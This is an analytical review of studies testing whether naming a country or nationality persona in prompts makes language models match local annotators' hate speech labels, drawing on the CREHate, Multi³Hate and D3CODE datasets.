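# Prompting language models with a nationality or persona to match local offensiveness thresholds

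## What it means to match a country's offence threshold

Researchers have begun to test large language models for part of content moderation, the work of deciding which online posts break a rule against hateful or offensive speech. People disagree about what counts as hateful, and their judgements differ partly by country. For the CREHate collection, described in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) showed annotators in five English-speaking countries a comment from either an Australian forum on Reddit or an Australian news channel's YouTube page. The commenter complained of special treatment for "real abbos", a slur for Aboriginal Australians. Most annotators in Australia, Britain and South Africa called the comment hateful, but most in Singapore and the United States did not.

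A model that gives a single verdict on this comment will contradict either two or three of those countries. A simple remedy is to name the country in the prompt, or to instruct the model to judge as someone from there. The new verdicts might then track the decisions of that country's annotators post by post, or they might only shift towards a general picture of the country, such as that people there are hard to shock.

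A country label is the majority verdict of one country's annotators on one post. A country's offence threshold is how severe a post must be before people there call it offensive or hateful, and countries can differ over either word. "Hateful" can be the narrower term. Lee and colleagues told annotators to reserve "hate" for attacks on inherent characteristics such as race or religion, so an obscene insult aimed at one man would not count as hate.

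### Four ways to put a country in a prompt

A country cue is any wording in a prompt that names a country. Researchers have written these cues in at least four ways, and they often treat the results as answers to the same question.

The cue can be the country where a text was posted. Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Personified*, opened their prompts with "The following statement was made in" and a country's name, then asked whether the statement was hateful. This is information about the text, which platforms already hold as location data. It may help a model work out what a slang word refers to, but it doesn't specify whose standard the model should apply.

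In some prompts, Lee and colleagues instead asked whether a post was hate or not in Singapore. This wording makes the standard local but doesn't specify whether that means local opinion, law or custom.

A nationality persona is an instruction to answer as a person from the country. Lee and colleagues use the short form "You are from Singapore", and another of their prompts asks for "a very typical person" in the country. The second request is slightly different because many Singaporeans are not typical.

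In a group forecast, the model predicts how members of a group would judge, without role-playing one of them. For survey questions, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) used the wording "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?" in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*.

These requests can have opposite correct answers. A prompt that places the Australian comment in Australia gives the model a reason to recognize the slur and flag it. If the prompt instead asks whether the same comment is hateful in the United States, the correct answer is no, according to the American country label. Both prompts contain a country cue, but a study that pooled them would average over two different tasks.

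Lee and colleagues pooled the two kinds of prompt, reporting the average over five templates, two of which name a place of judgement and three of which set up a persona. Their guidelines asked annotators to label from their own cultural perspective and also to "think how the people from your nationality would think", so a CREHate country label also mixes the annotators' own opinions with their predictions of their compatriots' opinions.

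Wedgwood and colleagues tested whether the prompt's wording matters, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll about religion, work, politics and morals. They measured how far a model's answers were from those of real respondents on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.4, the distance shrank by 0.007 when the user mentioned being from the country, by 0.031 under a nationality persona and by 0.073 under a group forecast. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it shrank by 0.018 to 0.019 under all three wordings. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to moderation, because the questions cover topics such as God and work rather than abusive comments, but a result for one wording can't be assumed to hold for the others.

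### Cut-offs and rankings

Suppose that annotators in two countries ranked the same posts from mildest to worst. The countries have a cut-off difference if their rankings match but they draw the boundary of "hateful" at different points. A ranking difference arises when they order the posts differently because a slur, a party name or a joke means something in one country that it doesn't mean in the other.

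The labels on a single post can't show whether two countries rank posts differently or only have different cut-offs. American annotators may not have recognised the Australian slur, or they may have recognised it but have a higher cut-off. CREHate also contains a racist joke about trees in Harlem, a historically Black neighbourhood of New York. The American majority called it hateful and the South African majority did not, the reverse of their split on the Australian comment. The American labels therefore place the Harlem joke above the Australian comment in offensiveness, while the South African labels place it below. Different cut-offs on a shared ranking can't produce that pattern, so, allowing for noise in small groups of annotators, the rankings differ.

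*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) found ranking differences in a larger survey of 1,696 internet users in eight countries. Perceived severity rose along a similar exponential curve in all eight countries, but which content people ranked as highly severe varied significantly between them.

Psychologists have a formal version of this distinction in signal detection theory, which treats a judge as someone who says "yes" whenever the evidence passes some level. Take H as the share of truly hateful posts that the judge flags, F as the share of harmless posts that the judge flags, and z as the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

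d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the judge separates hateful posts from harmless ones. The criterion, c, is the judge's cut-off for flagging a post, and a higher c means fewer flags.

Rasch models, which come from educational testing, make a similar split for individual annotators. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies one to hate speech: each comment has a score θ for how hateful it is, and each rater has a severity α. For a plain yes-or-no question the model reduces to

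log [p / (1 − p)] = θ − α

where p is the probability that the rater calls the comment hateful. (The word "severity" is confusing here, because a rater with a high α flags less.) These personal cut-offs are stable enough to measure. An earlier model of the same family, in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), estimated them with a reliability of 94%. But each comment has only one θ, common to every rater, so the equation has no place for a country where people order the comments differently.

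A country cue could plausibly change a model's cut-off without changing its ranking. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern in refusals. It computed d′ and c for models given safe and unsafe requests, counting each refusal as a "yes". System prompts (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) mostly changed how readily the models refused, and had less effect on how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. Refusing a request is different from judging a post, so this is only a reason to check whether country cues have the same effect.

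### A toy example

Suppose a model ranks ten posts from 1 (mildest) to 10 (worst). With no country in the prompt, it flags posts 5 to 10. When given a nationality persona for either of two invented countries, P and Q, it becomes more lenient and flags only posts 7 to 10.

| Post | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, no country | – | – | – | – | hate | hate | hate | hate | hate | hate |
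| Model, persona for P or Q | – | – | – | – | – | – | hate | hate | hate | hate |
| Labels of country P | – | – | – | – | – | – | hate | hate | hate | hate |
| Labels of country Q | – | hate | hate | – | – | – | – | – | hate | hate |

People in P rank the posts exactly as the model does, but their cut-off is higher than the model's default. With the persona, the model reproduces their labels perfectly.

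People in Q also call four posts in ten hateful, but not the same four. Posts 2 and 3 contain a slur that only locals know, and posts 7 and 8 contain a swear word that people there treat as banter. The persona flags four posts, so it matches Q's overall hate rate, but it gets four of the ten posts wrong. Changing the cut-off again would get at most eight posts right, by flagging only posts 9 and 10, and would still miss both posts with the local slur. To catch those two by cut-off alone, the model would have to flag every post from 2 upwards.

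### The measures

Most scores in this literature are calculated from four counts. True positives (TP) are posts that are hateful according to both the model and the country label, and true negatives (TN) are posts that are harmless according to both. False positives (FP) are posts that are hateful only according to the model, and false negatives (FN) are posts that are hateful only according to the country label. The total number of posts is n.

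Accuracy on country labels = (TP + TN) / n

Share flagged = (TP + FP) / n

False negative rate = FN / (TP + FN)

Accuracy flatters a model when one answer is common. According to Masud and colleagues, 871 of the 1,580 CREHate posts have an overall label of non-hate, so a model that never flagged anything would score 55% against those labels with a false negative rate of 100%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

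κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is accuracy and E is expected chance agreement. If the model flags a share m of the posts and the annotators flag a share h, then E = mh + (1 − m)(1 − h). Perfect agreement scores 1. Chance-level agreement scores 0, as does a model that never flags a post.

Masud and colleagues call the share flagged the "predicted hate-label ratio" and exclude unusable answers from it. They also multiply κ by the share of usable answers, which lowers the score of a model that often gives unusable ones.

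For the toy example the measures come out as follows.

| | Accuracy | κ | Share flagged by model | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country, scored on P | 80% | 0.62 | 60% | 0% |
| Persona, scored on P | 100% | 1.00 | 40% | 0% |
| No country, scored on Q | 40% | −0.15 | 60% | 50% |
| Persona, scored on Q | 60% | 0.17 | 40% | 50% |

The persona adds 20 points of accuracy in Q without using any knowledge of Q. All of the gain comes from leniency on posts 5 and 6, and the false negative rate doesn't change because the model still fails to flag the two local slurs. Even d′ is misleading here, rising from −0.43 to +0.43 although the model's ranking of the posts never changed. This happens because the formula assumes that hateful and harmless posts form two bell curves of equal width along the model's scale, but Q's hateful posts are at both ends of it.

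A comparison with the no-country prompt therefore can't show that the country's name did any work. Perhaps any country's name would have made the model more lenient. When a study has scored every prompt against every country's labels, there is a better comparison, here called the matched-country gain. Write A(Y, X) for accuracy on country X's labels when the prompt names country Y. With K countries,

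gain for X = A(X, X) − [sum of A(Y, X) over all Y other than X] / (K − 1)

In the toy example, naming either country produces identical verdicts, so the gain is zero for both P and Q, even though the score for P is perfect. A positive gain would show that the specific name mattered, but not that the model understood local meanings, since a model that had only learned to be strict for one country and lenient for another could also have a positive gain. Checking for that understanding requires looking at which posts the model got right.

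### Why a changed verdict is not a better one

Studies often report how many verdicts a country cue altered. On a yes-or-no question each altered verdict either corrects an error or creates one. If the cue flips a share f of the verdicts, and a share g of those flips are corrections, then

change in accuracy = f × (2g − 1)

Accuracy stays the same when half of the flipped verdicts are corrections, however many verdicts flip. If a model already agrees with most of a country's labels, random flips lower its accuracy. For example, if it agrees with 80% of the labels and a cue flips 8% of its verdicts at random, four in five of those flips would make a correct verdict wrong, and accuracy would fall by 4.8 points.

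Wedgwood and colleagues therefore measure the two quantities separately. Shift magnitude is the distance between a model's answers with and without the cue. Directional alignment is how much closer the cue brings the answer to the human responses. When the user claimed to be from a given country, the answers of Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model, shifted by 0.169 on average but ended up 0.007 further from those of people in that country. Its group forecasts for Britain, Canada and the United States also shifted noticeably, but only about a quarter of the answers improved and about 40% got worse.

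### Nationality as a stand-in for culture

A prompt that reproduced a country's labels exactly would match the particular people who did the labelling, and nationality describes them only roughly. Lee and colleagues treat culture and nationality as the same thing in their study, and call this a starting point. Masud and colleagues likewise describe geography and language as proxies.

The CREHate annotators show how rough the proxy can be. About 73% of the South Africans were in their twenties, against 3% of the Americans, and the two groups came through different crowdsourcing sites. Some of the difference between the two countries' labels may therefore reflect age or the type of crowdworker. Majority voting also hides how much annotators within a country disagreed, because a three-to-two split and a unanimous vote produce the same label.

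A country's majority label also hides differences within the country. One CREHate post calls the attitude of Malays "holier than thou". The Australian and British majorities labelled it hateful, but the Singaporean majority did not. Malays are a minority in Singapore, and the published demographics list every Singaporean annotator only as Asian, so readers cannot tell whether any were Malay or, if so, how they voted.

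## How far human annotators differ by country

A country cue can help only if people in different countries disagree about posts more than people within one country do. Three collections of human judgements allow that comparison: CREHate covers five English-speaking countries, Multi³Hate has memes in five languages, and D3CODE covers 21 countries. All three contain more disputed material than an ordinary social media feed because the researchers picked many of the items for being contentious.

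### Five English-speaking countries

CREHate contains 1,580 English posts. Lee and colleagues took 980 of them from SBIC, an older collection of mostly North American posts, keeping about two hateful posts for every harmless one. For the other 600, they asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa which groups attract abuse in their country and what words the abusers use. They then searched local Reddit forums and the YouTube channels of local news organisations for comments about those groups. Two local annotators labelled each of 300 candidate comments per country, and the researchers kept 50 that both called hateful, 50 that neither did and 50 on which the two disagreed.

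The 1,061 annotators came from those four countries and the United States. Every post received five votes per country. All five country labels matched on 56.2% of posts, four of the five matched on another 25.5%, and they split three to two on the remaining 18.3%. Any two countries' labels agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. Agreement was lower on the local posts (76.2%) than on the SBIC posts (80.5%), and lowest on the Australian ones (72.9%).

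Lee and colleagues also ran McNemar's test, which checks whether one of two judges uses the label "hate" more often than the other. The result was significant for eight of the ten pairs of countries, so annotators in most of these pairs differ in how readily they use the label.

Two of the researchers read 400 of the 692 posts on which countries disagreed and assigned each a likely cause. They attributed 44.3% to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. The most common specific cause was sarcasm, followed by personal bias on divisive topics, swearing, and missing background knowledge. They were guessing from the text, since nobody asked the annotators to explain their votes. Sarcasm and politics also divide people in the same country, so these results don't show that culture caused the disagreements. Missing background knowledge is the most clearly local cause, and it came up more often in the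 local posts.

### Disagreement within each country

Krippendorff's alpha has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but works for a whole group of annotators:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In CREHate, α ranges from 0.344 among Singaporeans to 0.462 among Americans. Lee and colleagues describe these values as similar to or better than those for earlier datasets of toxic language. If annotators use both labels equally often, so that chance disagreement is 50%, two Singaporeans would give the same verdict on about 67% of posts and two Americans on about 73%.

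When individuals disagree this much, the majority vote of five annotators is an unstable target. If 60% of people in a country consider a post hateful, five people chosen at random from that country would still produce a "non-hate" majority about 32% of the time.

The table below shows roughly how much this matters. The last two columns are estimates, not published results. They assume that votes split about evenly between the two labels, and that the share of people who would call a post hateful follows a beta distribution (a standard curve for proportions) matching each country's α.

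| Country | Recruitment site | α | Estimated agreement between two separate panels of five | Estimated accuracy of a judge who knew the true majority view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mechanical Turk | 0.462 | 84% | 88% |
| Britain | Prolific | 0.425 | 82% | 87% |
| Australia | Prolific | 0.408 | 82% | 87% |
| South Africa | Prolific | 0.351 | 79% | 85% |
| Singapore | Tictag | 0.344 | 79% | 85% |

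On these estimates, two panels from the same country would agree on about 81% of posts on average, barely more than the 78.8% for panels from different countries. Five panels from one country would all agree on only about 62% of posts, compared with the 56.2% that CREHate found across five countries. Most of the disagreement across the five countries would probably have appeared even without national differences.

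To test whether chance could explain the differences between countries, Lee and colleagues pooled the 25 votes on each post, drew two random groups of five regardless of country, and compared the groups' majority votes. Over 100,000 repetitions, the random groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The average pair of countries agreed less often, by about 2.6 standard deviations, and Singapore and South Africa by 8.4. Australia and Britain agreed more often than the random groups, by 3.2 standard deviations.

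This is good evidence that the differences between countries aren't due to chance alone. But the standard deviation is small, so a gap of 2.6 standard deviations is only about two posts in a hundred.

### Cultural distance and recruitment

Annotators from countries with less similar cultures agreed less with each other. Lee and colleagues compared the agreement between each pair of countries with the pair's score on the Kogut–Singh index, which combines differences in national scores for values such as individualism into a single measure of cultural distance. The correlation was −0.658 (p = 0.039).

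That result depends heavily on Singapore. There are only ten pairs of countries, and the four that include Singapore have distances between 2.2 and 3.8, while the other six are below 0.5. The correlation therefore shows little more than that Singapore's labels were unusual. Of the other four countries, South Africa is the closest to Singapore on the index, but its labels agreed least with Singapore's.

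Singapore is also the only country whose annotators came from Tictag. The Americans came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where Lee and colleagues accepted only workers with the site's "Masters" status, and the other three groups came from Prolific. CREHate alone therefore can't separate the views of Singaporeans from the habits of people who work on Tictag. Race also complicates the comparison, because labels varied significantly with the annotator's race. The Singaporean annotators were all Asian, 77% of the South Africans were Black, and 87% of the Americans were white.

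However, one comparison suggests that recruitment sites don't fully explain the differences. The Australians, British and South Africans all used Prolific, yet the South Africans agreed less with the other two groups than the Americans did. Age doesn't explain this for the Australians, since about 52% of them were in their twenties, closer to the South African share than to the American one.

### Memes judged by users of one site

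Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) removed the difference in recruitment sites in *Multi³Hate* by recruiting all 445 annotators through Prolific. The annotators came from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. They had to be native speakers who had spent most of their lives in the country and identified with only one culture. They also had to live there, although the researchers relaxed this rule for India and China when they ran out of participants. The dataset has 300 memes with captions in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and each country's annotators judged the versions in their own language. Every version received at least five votes.

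Pairs of countries agreed on 74% of the memes on average, from 67% for the United States and India to 78% for the United States and Germany. All five countries agreed on 44%. Randomly mixed groups agreed on 79%, about five points more than the average pair of countries, and this gap is more than twice the gap in CREHate. Agreement within countries was no worse than in CREHate, with α between 0.39 and 0.47, so noisier annotation can't explain the larger gap. The countries here differ more from one another, and translation may have added some differences, although two native speakers checked each language.

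A majority of the American annotators called 51% of the memes hateful, compared with 60% in India and 63% in China. If Americans and Indians ranked the memes identically by hatefulness and differed only in their cut-offs, they would disagree on 9% of them, but they disagreed on 33%. The remaining disagreement must come from different rankings, chance, or both.

Some of the disagreement clearly comes from local meaning. One meme jokes about arriving in Cologne in time for New Year, and Germans were the only national group in which most annotators flagged it. The joke refers to New Year's Eve 2015, when hundreds of people in the city reported sexual offences and a national argument about refugees followed. Agreement also varied by topic, averaging 78% for memes about religion but 61% for memes about transgender people, where American and Chinese annotators agreed only 42% of the time. The 42%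 figure is probably based on about 20 memes, since the 300 memes were spread over 15 topics.

Bui and colleagues also asked seven bilingual people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why the two countries' labels differed. About 85% of the explanations fit four cultural themes: sensitivity about minorities, social norms, historical and political context, and stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Another 10% were about ambiguity and 5% were about language errors. The 85% is probably too high, because asking people why two cultures disagree about a meme encourages cultural answers even when the labels differ by chance.

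### Twenty-one countries and individual differences

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covers far more of the world, with 4,309 participants from 21 countries grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The full set of 4,554 comments came from two public datasets released by Jigsaw, a Google unit. The researchers chose half of the comments because earlier annotators had tended to disagree about them, 40% because they mention a gender, religion or sexual orientation, and the rest for their moral language.

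Each comment in D3CODE has at least three ratings per region, or 24 in total. These are spread over 21 countries, so a country often has only one or two ratings for a given comment. The dataset can show how strict a country's participants are on average, but it can't provide reliable country labels for individual comments.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) analysed the same participants in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* and found that average ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab region, 1.13 in Latin America and 0.80 in both Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries). The differences remained after the researchers accounted for age, gender and socio-economic status. They were weaker but still present among the half of the participants who had received a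 definition of extremely offensive language.

But individual ratings within these regions had standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.5, several times the largest gap between regional averages. China had the lowest average of any country, below 0.6, and its participants had an unusual age profile, with more than two-thirds aged 30 to 50.

A region's overall strictness also doesn't always predict its verdict on a particular comment. One comment mocked Christian supporters of Donald Trump for defending a "child predator". Most raters in Oceania, one of the two most lenient regions, called it offensive, but most in the Arab region, the strictest, did not. Like the split over the Harlem joke, this suggests that regions rank comments differently, although majorities from as few as three raters are very noisy.

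Davani and colleagues also compared agreement within each region with agreement with outsiders. The ratio was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North America, but 1.00 for the Sinosphere, whose participants agreed with one another no more than with everyone else. Even within regions, agreement was very low, at 0.09 to 0.14 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

Participants also answered a questionnaire with 36 statements about six moral concerns. Two of the concerns, care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), statistically accounted for part of the regional difference. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the difference was 0.05 points.

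A country's average care score had a larger estimated effect than an annotator's own score, but the national effect was not significant (0.27, p = 0.087). Davani and colleagues therefore concluded that personal values mattered more than national ones, though 21 countries may be too few to confirm a national effect.

The overall split of the variation is much stronger evidence that individuals differ more than countries. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9%, and between regions for 0.7%. Knowing how easily a particular person takes offence would therefore help predict their ratings far more than knowing where they live.

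These percentages measure general strictness, so they could fail to reflect how people in a country react to a particular comment. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how labels vary on the same post. In the D3CODE dataset, they considered traits including country, region, age, gender and socio-economic status, and no single trait explained more than 6.2% of that variation. The maximum was 2.6% and 1.7% in two other datasets, which record gender, race, age and education but not country. Agreement between two people from the same group differed by at most 3.1 percentage points from agreement between two people from different groups.

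Countries' majority labels can differ even when nationality explains little of the variation in individual votes. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another call a post hateful. With equal numbers of votes from each country, nationality explains only 4% of the variation, yet the two majorities disagree.

### The ceiling for a country cue

On the 56.2% of CREHate posts where all five country labels match, the right answer is the same for every country. A cue might still correct a mistake on these posts, but if the model's answer changes with the country named, it must be wrong for at least one country. Any legitimate gain from matching the cue to the annotators' country must therefore come from the other 692 posts.

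Two countries' labels in CREHate differ on an average of 21.2% of posts, so a model that reproduced every country's labels would have an average matched-country gain of 21.2 points. It would have to predict the quirks of the five people who voted on each post, which it could not infer from a country name.

A fairer standard is a new panel of five people from the same country. By the estimates above, such a panel would match about 81% of its country's labels, compared with 78.8% for a panel from one of the other countries, a gain of only about two points. That estimate could easily be off by a couple of points either way, and the gain would vary by country. A new Singaporean panel would match about 79% of Singapore's labels, five points more than a South African panel does. A model that knew the true majority view on every post could do slightly better than a panel, since it wouldn't add the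 noise of five more voters, but it would still match only about 85% to 88% of CREHate's labels.

The same calculation gives a larger possible gain for the memes in Multi³Hate, about eight points. A new panel from the same country would match about 82% of the labels, and a foreign panel would match 74%.

These small ceilings make it hard to detect a useful cue on CREHate. With 1,580 posts and an accuracy near 80%, the usual margin of error is about two points either way, as large as the gain expected from asking five more locals. Testing different country names on the same posts makes the comparison more precise, but a modest real improvement could still go undetected. A gain of ten points or more would be suspicious, because the labels are public and a model may have seen them in training.

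## Naming a country and scoring against that country's annotators

The most direct test of a country cue is to name a country in the prompt and compare the model's judgments with labels from people who live there. Lee and colleagues and Masud and colleagues did this with the CREHate posts, and Bui and colleagues did it with the Multi³Hate memes. Their results seem to conflict, because the cue barely affected one model, improved another and made a third worse.

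### GPT-4 without a country cue

Lee and colleagues first asked five models to label the CREHate posts with no country in the prompt. They wrote five versions of the question, ran each with the answer options in both orders, and averaged the ten results. Every prompt included the definition of hate speech that the human annotators had read. The most accurate model was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023.

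| Labels | GPT-4, all posts | GPT-4, posts with a unanimous vote in that country |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.64% | 95.25% |
| Britain | 79.66% | 94.29% |
| South Africa | 78.03% | 92.82% |
| Australia | 78.02% | 93.54% |
| Singapore | 74.65% | 87.11% |

GPT-4 matched American labels six points more often than Singaporean ones. Singapore's noisier labels could explain up to half of that gap. By the previous section's estimates, even a judge who knew the true majority view in each country would score about three points lower on Singapore's labels.

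To check for this, Lee and colleagues looked only at posts on which all five of a country's annotators agreed. The gap between the United States and Singapore grew to 8.1 points. Unanimous votes are much more reliable than split ones. On the assumptions behind those estimates, a judge who knew the true majority view would match about 99% of the unanimous American labels and 98.5% of the Singaporean ones, so noise explains less than one point of the gap.

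The posts that annotators labeled unanimously differ by country, and the Singaporean ones may be harder for other reasons. GPT-4 may also disagree with Tictag's workers more than with Singaporeans in general. But it clearly agrees with this group of annotators less than with the others.

GPT-4 matched South African labels as often as Australian ones, even though the South African labels are noisier, so the South African result doesn't fit a simple pattern of favouring Western countries. Its 78% agreement with the South African labels is also close to the 79% that a second panel of South Africans would probably achieve.

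The other models didn't share a common pattern either. OPT, an older open model from Meta, matched American labels best and Singaporean labels worst, with a gap of five points. GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, matched Singaporean labels (71.9%) slightly better than American ones (70.6%). Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google, scored between 67.5% and 68.6% on all five sets of labels. On CREHate, only some models lean towards American annotators.

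### GPT-4 with a country named

Lee and colleagues then added a country to each of the five questions and ran GPT-4 again. They scored the verdicts for each named country against the labels from all five countries. Of the three studies, only theirs compares every mismatched pair of named country and annotator country on the same posts.

| Country named | British labels | American labels | Australian labels | South African labels | Singaporean labels |
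|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.66 | 80.64 | 78.02 | 78.03 | 74.65 |
| Britain | **79.66** | 80.28 | 77.97 | 77.36 | 73.52 |
| United States | 79.27 | **80.26** | 77.34 | 77.09 | 73.32 |
| Australia | 79.62 | 79.59 | **77.95** | 77.40 | 73.48 |
| South Africa | 79.07 | 79.61 | 77.38 | **77.44** | 72.91 |
| Singapore | 79.70 | 79.56 | 78.02 | 77.53 | **73.27** |

Bold marks the scores where the named country matches the labels. Naming Singapore lowered GPT-4's accuracy on Singapore's labels from 74.65% to 73.27%. Naming the matching country also lowered accuracy by 0.59 points for South Africa, 0.38 for the United States and 0.07 for Australia, and made no difference for Britain. Of the 25 scores with a country in the prompt, 22 are lower than the score without one, two are equal, and one is higher by 0.04 points.

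The cue changed 6.5% to 8% of GPT-4's verdicts, depending on the country. The 1.38-point loss for Singapore implies that only about 40% of the changed verdicts moved into agreement with Singapore's labels. Random changes would have done worse, correcting only about a quarter, because GPT-4 was originally wrong on about a quarter of Singapore's labels. The cue probably affected posts on which GPT-4 was already close to undecided, but it still introduced more errors than it removed.

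A small part of the loss came from answers that Lee and colleagues couldn't use. GPT-4 sometimes replied that it was an AI and had no geographical location. The share of unusable answers rose from 0.09% when the prompt named no country to between 0.22% and 0.42% when it named one, which is too small an increase to explain the loss on Singapore's labels.

### Calculating the matched-country gain

The matched-country gain, which compares the right name with the wrong ones, shows whether the particular name mattered.

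Naming Singapore in the prompt helped GPT-4 match Singaporean annotators no more, on average, than naming another country did. The prompt naming Singapore scored 73.27% on the Singaporean labels. The prompts naming the other four countries scored 73.52%, 73.32%, 73.48% and 72.91% on the same labels, an average of 73.31%, which is about 0.04 points higher.

| Labels | Matching name | Average of the four other names | Matched-country gain |
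|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 79.66 | (79.27 + 79.62 + 79.07 + 79.70) / 4 = 79.415 | +0.25 |
| United States | 80.26 | (80.28 + 79.59 + 79.61 + 79.56) / 4 = 79.760 | +0.50 |
| Australia | 77.95 | (77.97 + 77.34 + 77.38 + 78.02) / 4 = 77.678 | +0.27 |
| South Africa | 77.44 | (77.36 + 77.09 + 77.40 + 77.53) / 4 = 77.345 | +0.10 |
| Singapore | 73.27 | (73.52 + 73.32 + 73.48 + 72.91) / 4 = 73.308 | −0.04 |

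The five gains average 0.2 points, or between three and four posts out of 1,580. By the estimates in the previous section, a new panel of five local people would gain about two points.

Even the American gain of half a point could easily be chance. Adding a country changed GPT-4's verdicts on roughly 7% of posts. If switching from one country to another changed about as many, the difference in accuracy between the two prompts would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, larger than any gain in the table. Lee and colleagues didn't test these differences for significance. Their tests compare how well one prompt fits different countries' labels.

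Naming the annotators' own country never gave the highest accuracy. Naming Singapore did best on British, Australian and South African labels, and naming Britain did best on American and Singaporean ones. The margins are tiny, and this would happen about a third of the time even if the names were interchangeable. It therefore isn't evidence that the cues backfire, though a useful cue should have produced the opposite pattern.

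Singapore and South Africa provide a sharper test because their labels differ most often, on 26% of posts (about 411). Take the two scores where the name matches the labels and subtract the two where the names are swapped:

73.27 + 77.44 − 72.91 − 77.53 = 0.27 points

Posts on which the two countries agree cancel out of this sum. Each of the other 411 adds 2 if GPT-4 gives each country its own label, subtracts 2 if it swaps the labels, and adds nothing if it gives both countries the same label. The total is 0.27% of 1,580 posts, or about 4.3, so GPT-4 gave both countries their own labels on only about two more of these 411 posts than it gave swapped labels.

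These scores average two place wordings with three personas, so a small difference between the two kinds of wording could have gone unnoticed. But it seems unlikely that one kind works while the other fails. For the place wordings to gain two points on average, the personas would have to lose about one point on average. Telling GPT-4 that it came from Singapore would then have to make it match Singaporeans less well than telling it that it came from somewhere else.

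### Naming the place where a post was made

Masud and colleagues reported a more encouraging result on the same posts. They added a sentence to the prompt naming one of the five countries as the place of posting, and compared the model's agreement with that country's labels before and after. With Flan-T5-XXL, agreement rose for all five countries. They concluded that platforms should include location in their prompts.

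Masud and colleagues show each country's kappa only in a bar chart, but they also report the size of each change for Flan-T5-XXL as an effect size:

| Country | Effect size for kappa |
|---|---|
| South Africa | 1.495 |
| United States | 1.165 |
| Singapore | 0.834 |
| Australia | 0.729 |
| Britain | 0.707 |

All five changes were significant at the 5% level. The numbers are effect sizes, not increases in kappa, which can't exceed 1. In a paired test like this one, the effect size is normally the average change divided by how much the change varies, so a small but consistent improvement can produce a large value. Masud and colleagues don't specify what they paired, so it's hard to convert the effect sizes into numbers of posts.

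More seriously, they never scored the model's verdicts when prompted with one country against another country's labels. Agreement with Singaporeans rose when the prompt mentioned Singapore, but it might have risen just as much if the prompt had mentioned Britain. So the result shows that the added sentence helped Flan-T5-XXL, but not whether the country in it mattered.

Other results in the same paper give reasons to doubt that it did. In a separate experiment, Masud and colleagues began every prompt about a CREHate post by claiming that a man had annotated the post as hateful. The claim was the same for every post, so it gave no information about which posts were worse. Yet Flan-T5-XXL's kappa with the overall CREHate labels was 0.42, compared with 0.297 for the plain question. It was also 0.42 when the supposed annotator was a woman or a non-binary person. An uninformative opening sentence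 can therefore considerably improve this model's agreement with the labels, perhaps by correcting a poor cut-off.

They found something similar when they named a language instead of a country. GPT-3.5 judged posts in four languages from other datasets, with and without a sentence that identified the language. Kappa rose from 0.580 to 0.660 for Arabic, 0.344 to 0.425 for French, 0.502 to 0.537 for German and 0.242 to 0.371 for Hindi. The language was already clear from each post, so the sentence added no new information. The word "Hindi" might still have made GPT-3.5 rely more on Indian usage, but this experiment has no mismatched comparison either.

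The experiment also doesn't match the advice to use location data, because it mostly tested wrong locations. Masud and colleagues paired the same posts with all five countries. Only 150 of the 1,580 posts came from Singaporean forums and news channels, so the claim that a post was made in Singapore was false about 90% of the time. A platform would normally supply the true location, which could work better.

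The GPT-3.5 results on CREHate are weaker evidence still. Masud and colleagues ran it on only 500 posts because their access was limited, and they report no significance tests for the country results. With the cue, GPT-3.5 matched American, British and Australian labels better than South African and Singaporean ones. But Lee and colleagues, who used all 1,580 posts, different questions and no cue, found that GPT-3.5 matched Singapore's labels better than America's. Which country a model appears to favour can evidently depend on the wording and the sample.

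### Memes from five countries

Bui and colleagues tested five large models that can read images: GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the open models Qwen2-VL, LLaVA OneVision and InternVL2. Each model judged the memes in all five languages, both from the image alone and with the caption also typed out in the prompt, which makes ten settings per model and 50 in total. The questions were in English and named no country.

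In 42 of the 50 settings, the model matched American labels best. It matched Indian labels worst in 30 settings and Chinese labels worst in 19. For example, when GPT-4o judged the English memes from the image alone, it matched 75.8% of American labels, 72.2% of German, 69.2% of Mexican, 68.7% of Chinese and 63.1% of Indian labels.

The count of 42 makes the pattern look more certain than it is, because the settings all use the same 300 memes and the same five models. American annotators also agreed with one another slightly more than the other groups, which makes their labels easier for any judge to match. Neither point explains the low Indian scores, though. The American annotators' majority labels matched India's on 67% of memes, compared with 63.1% for GPT-4o.

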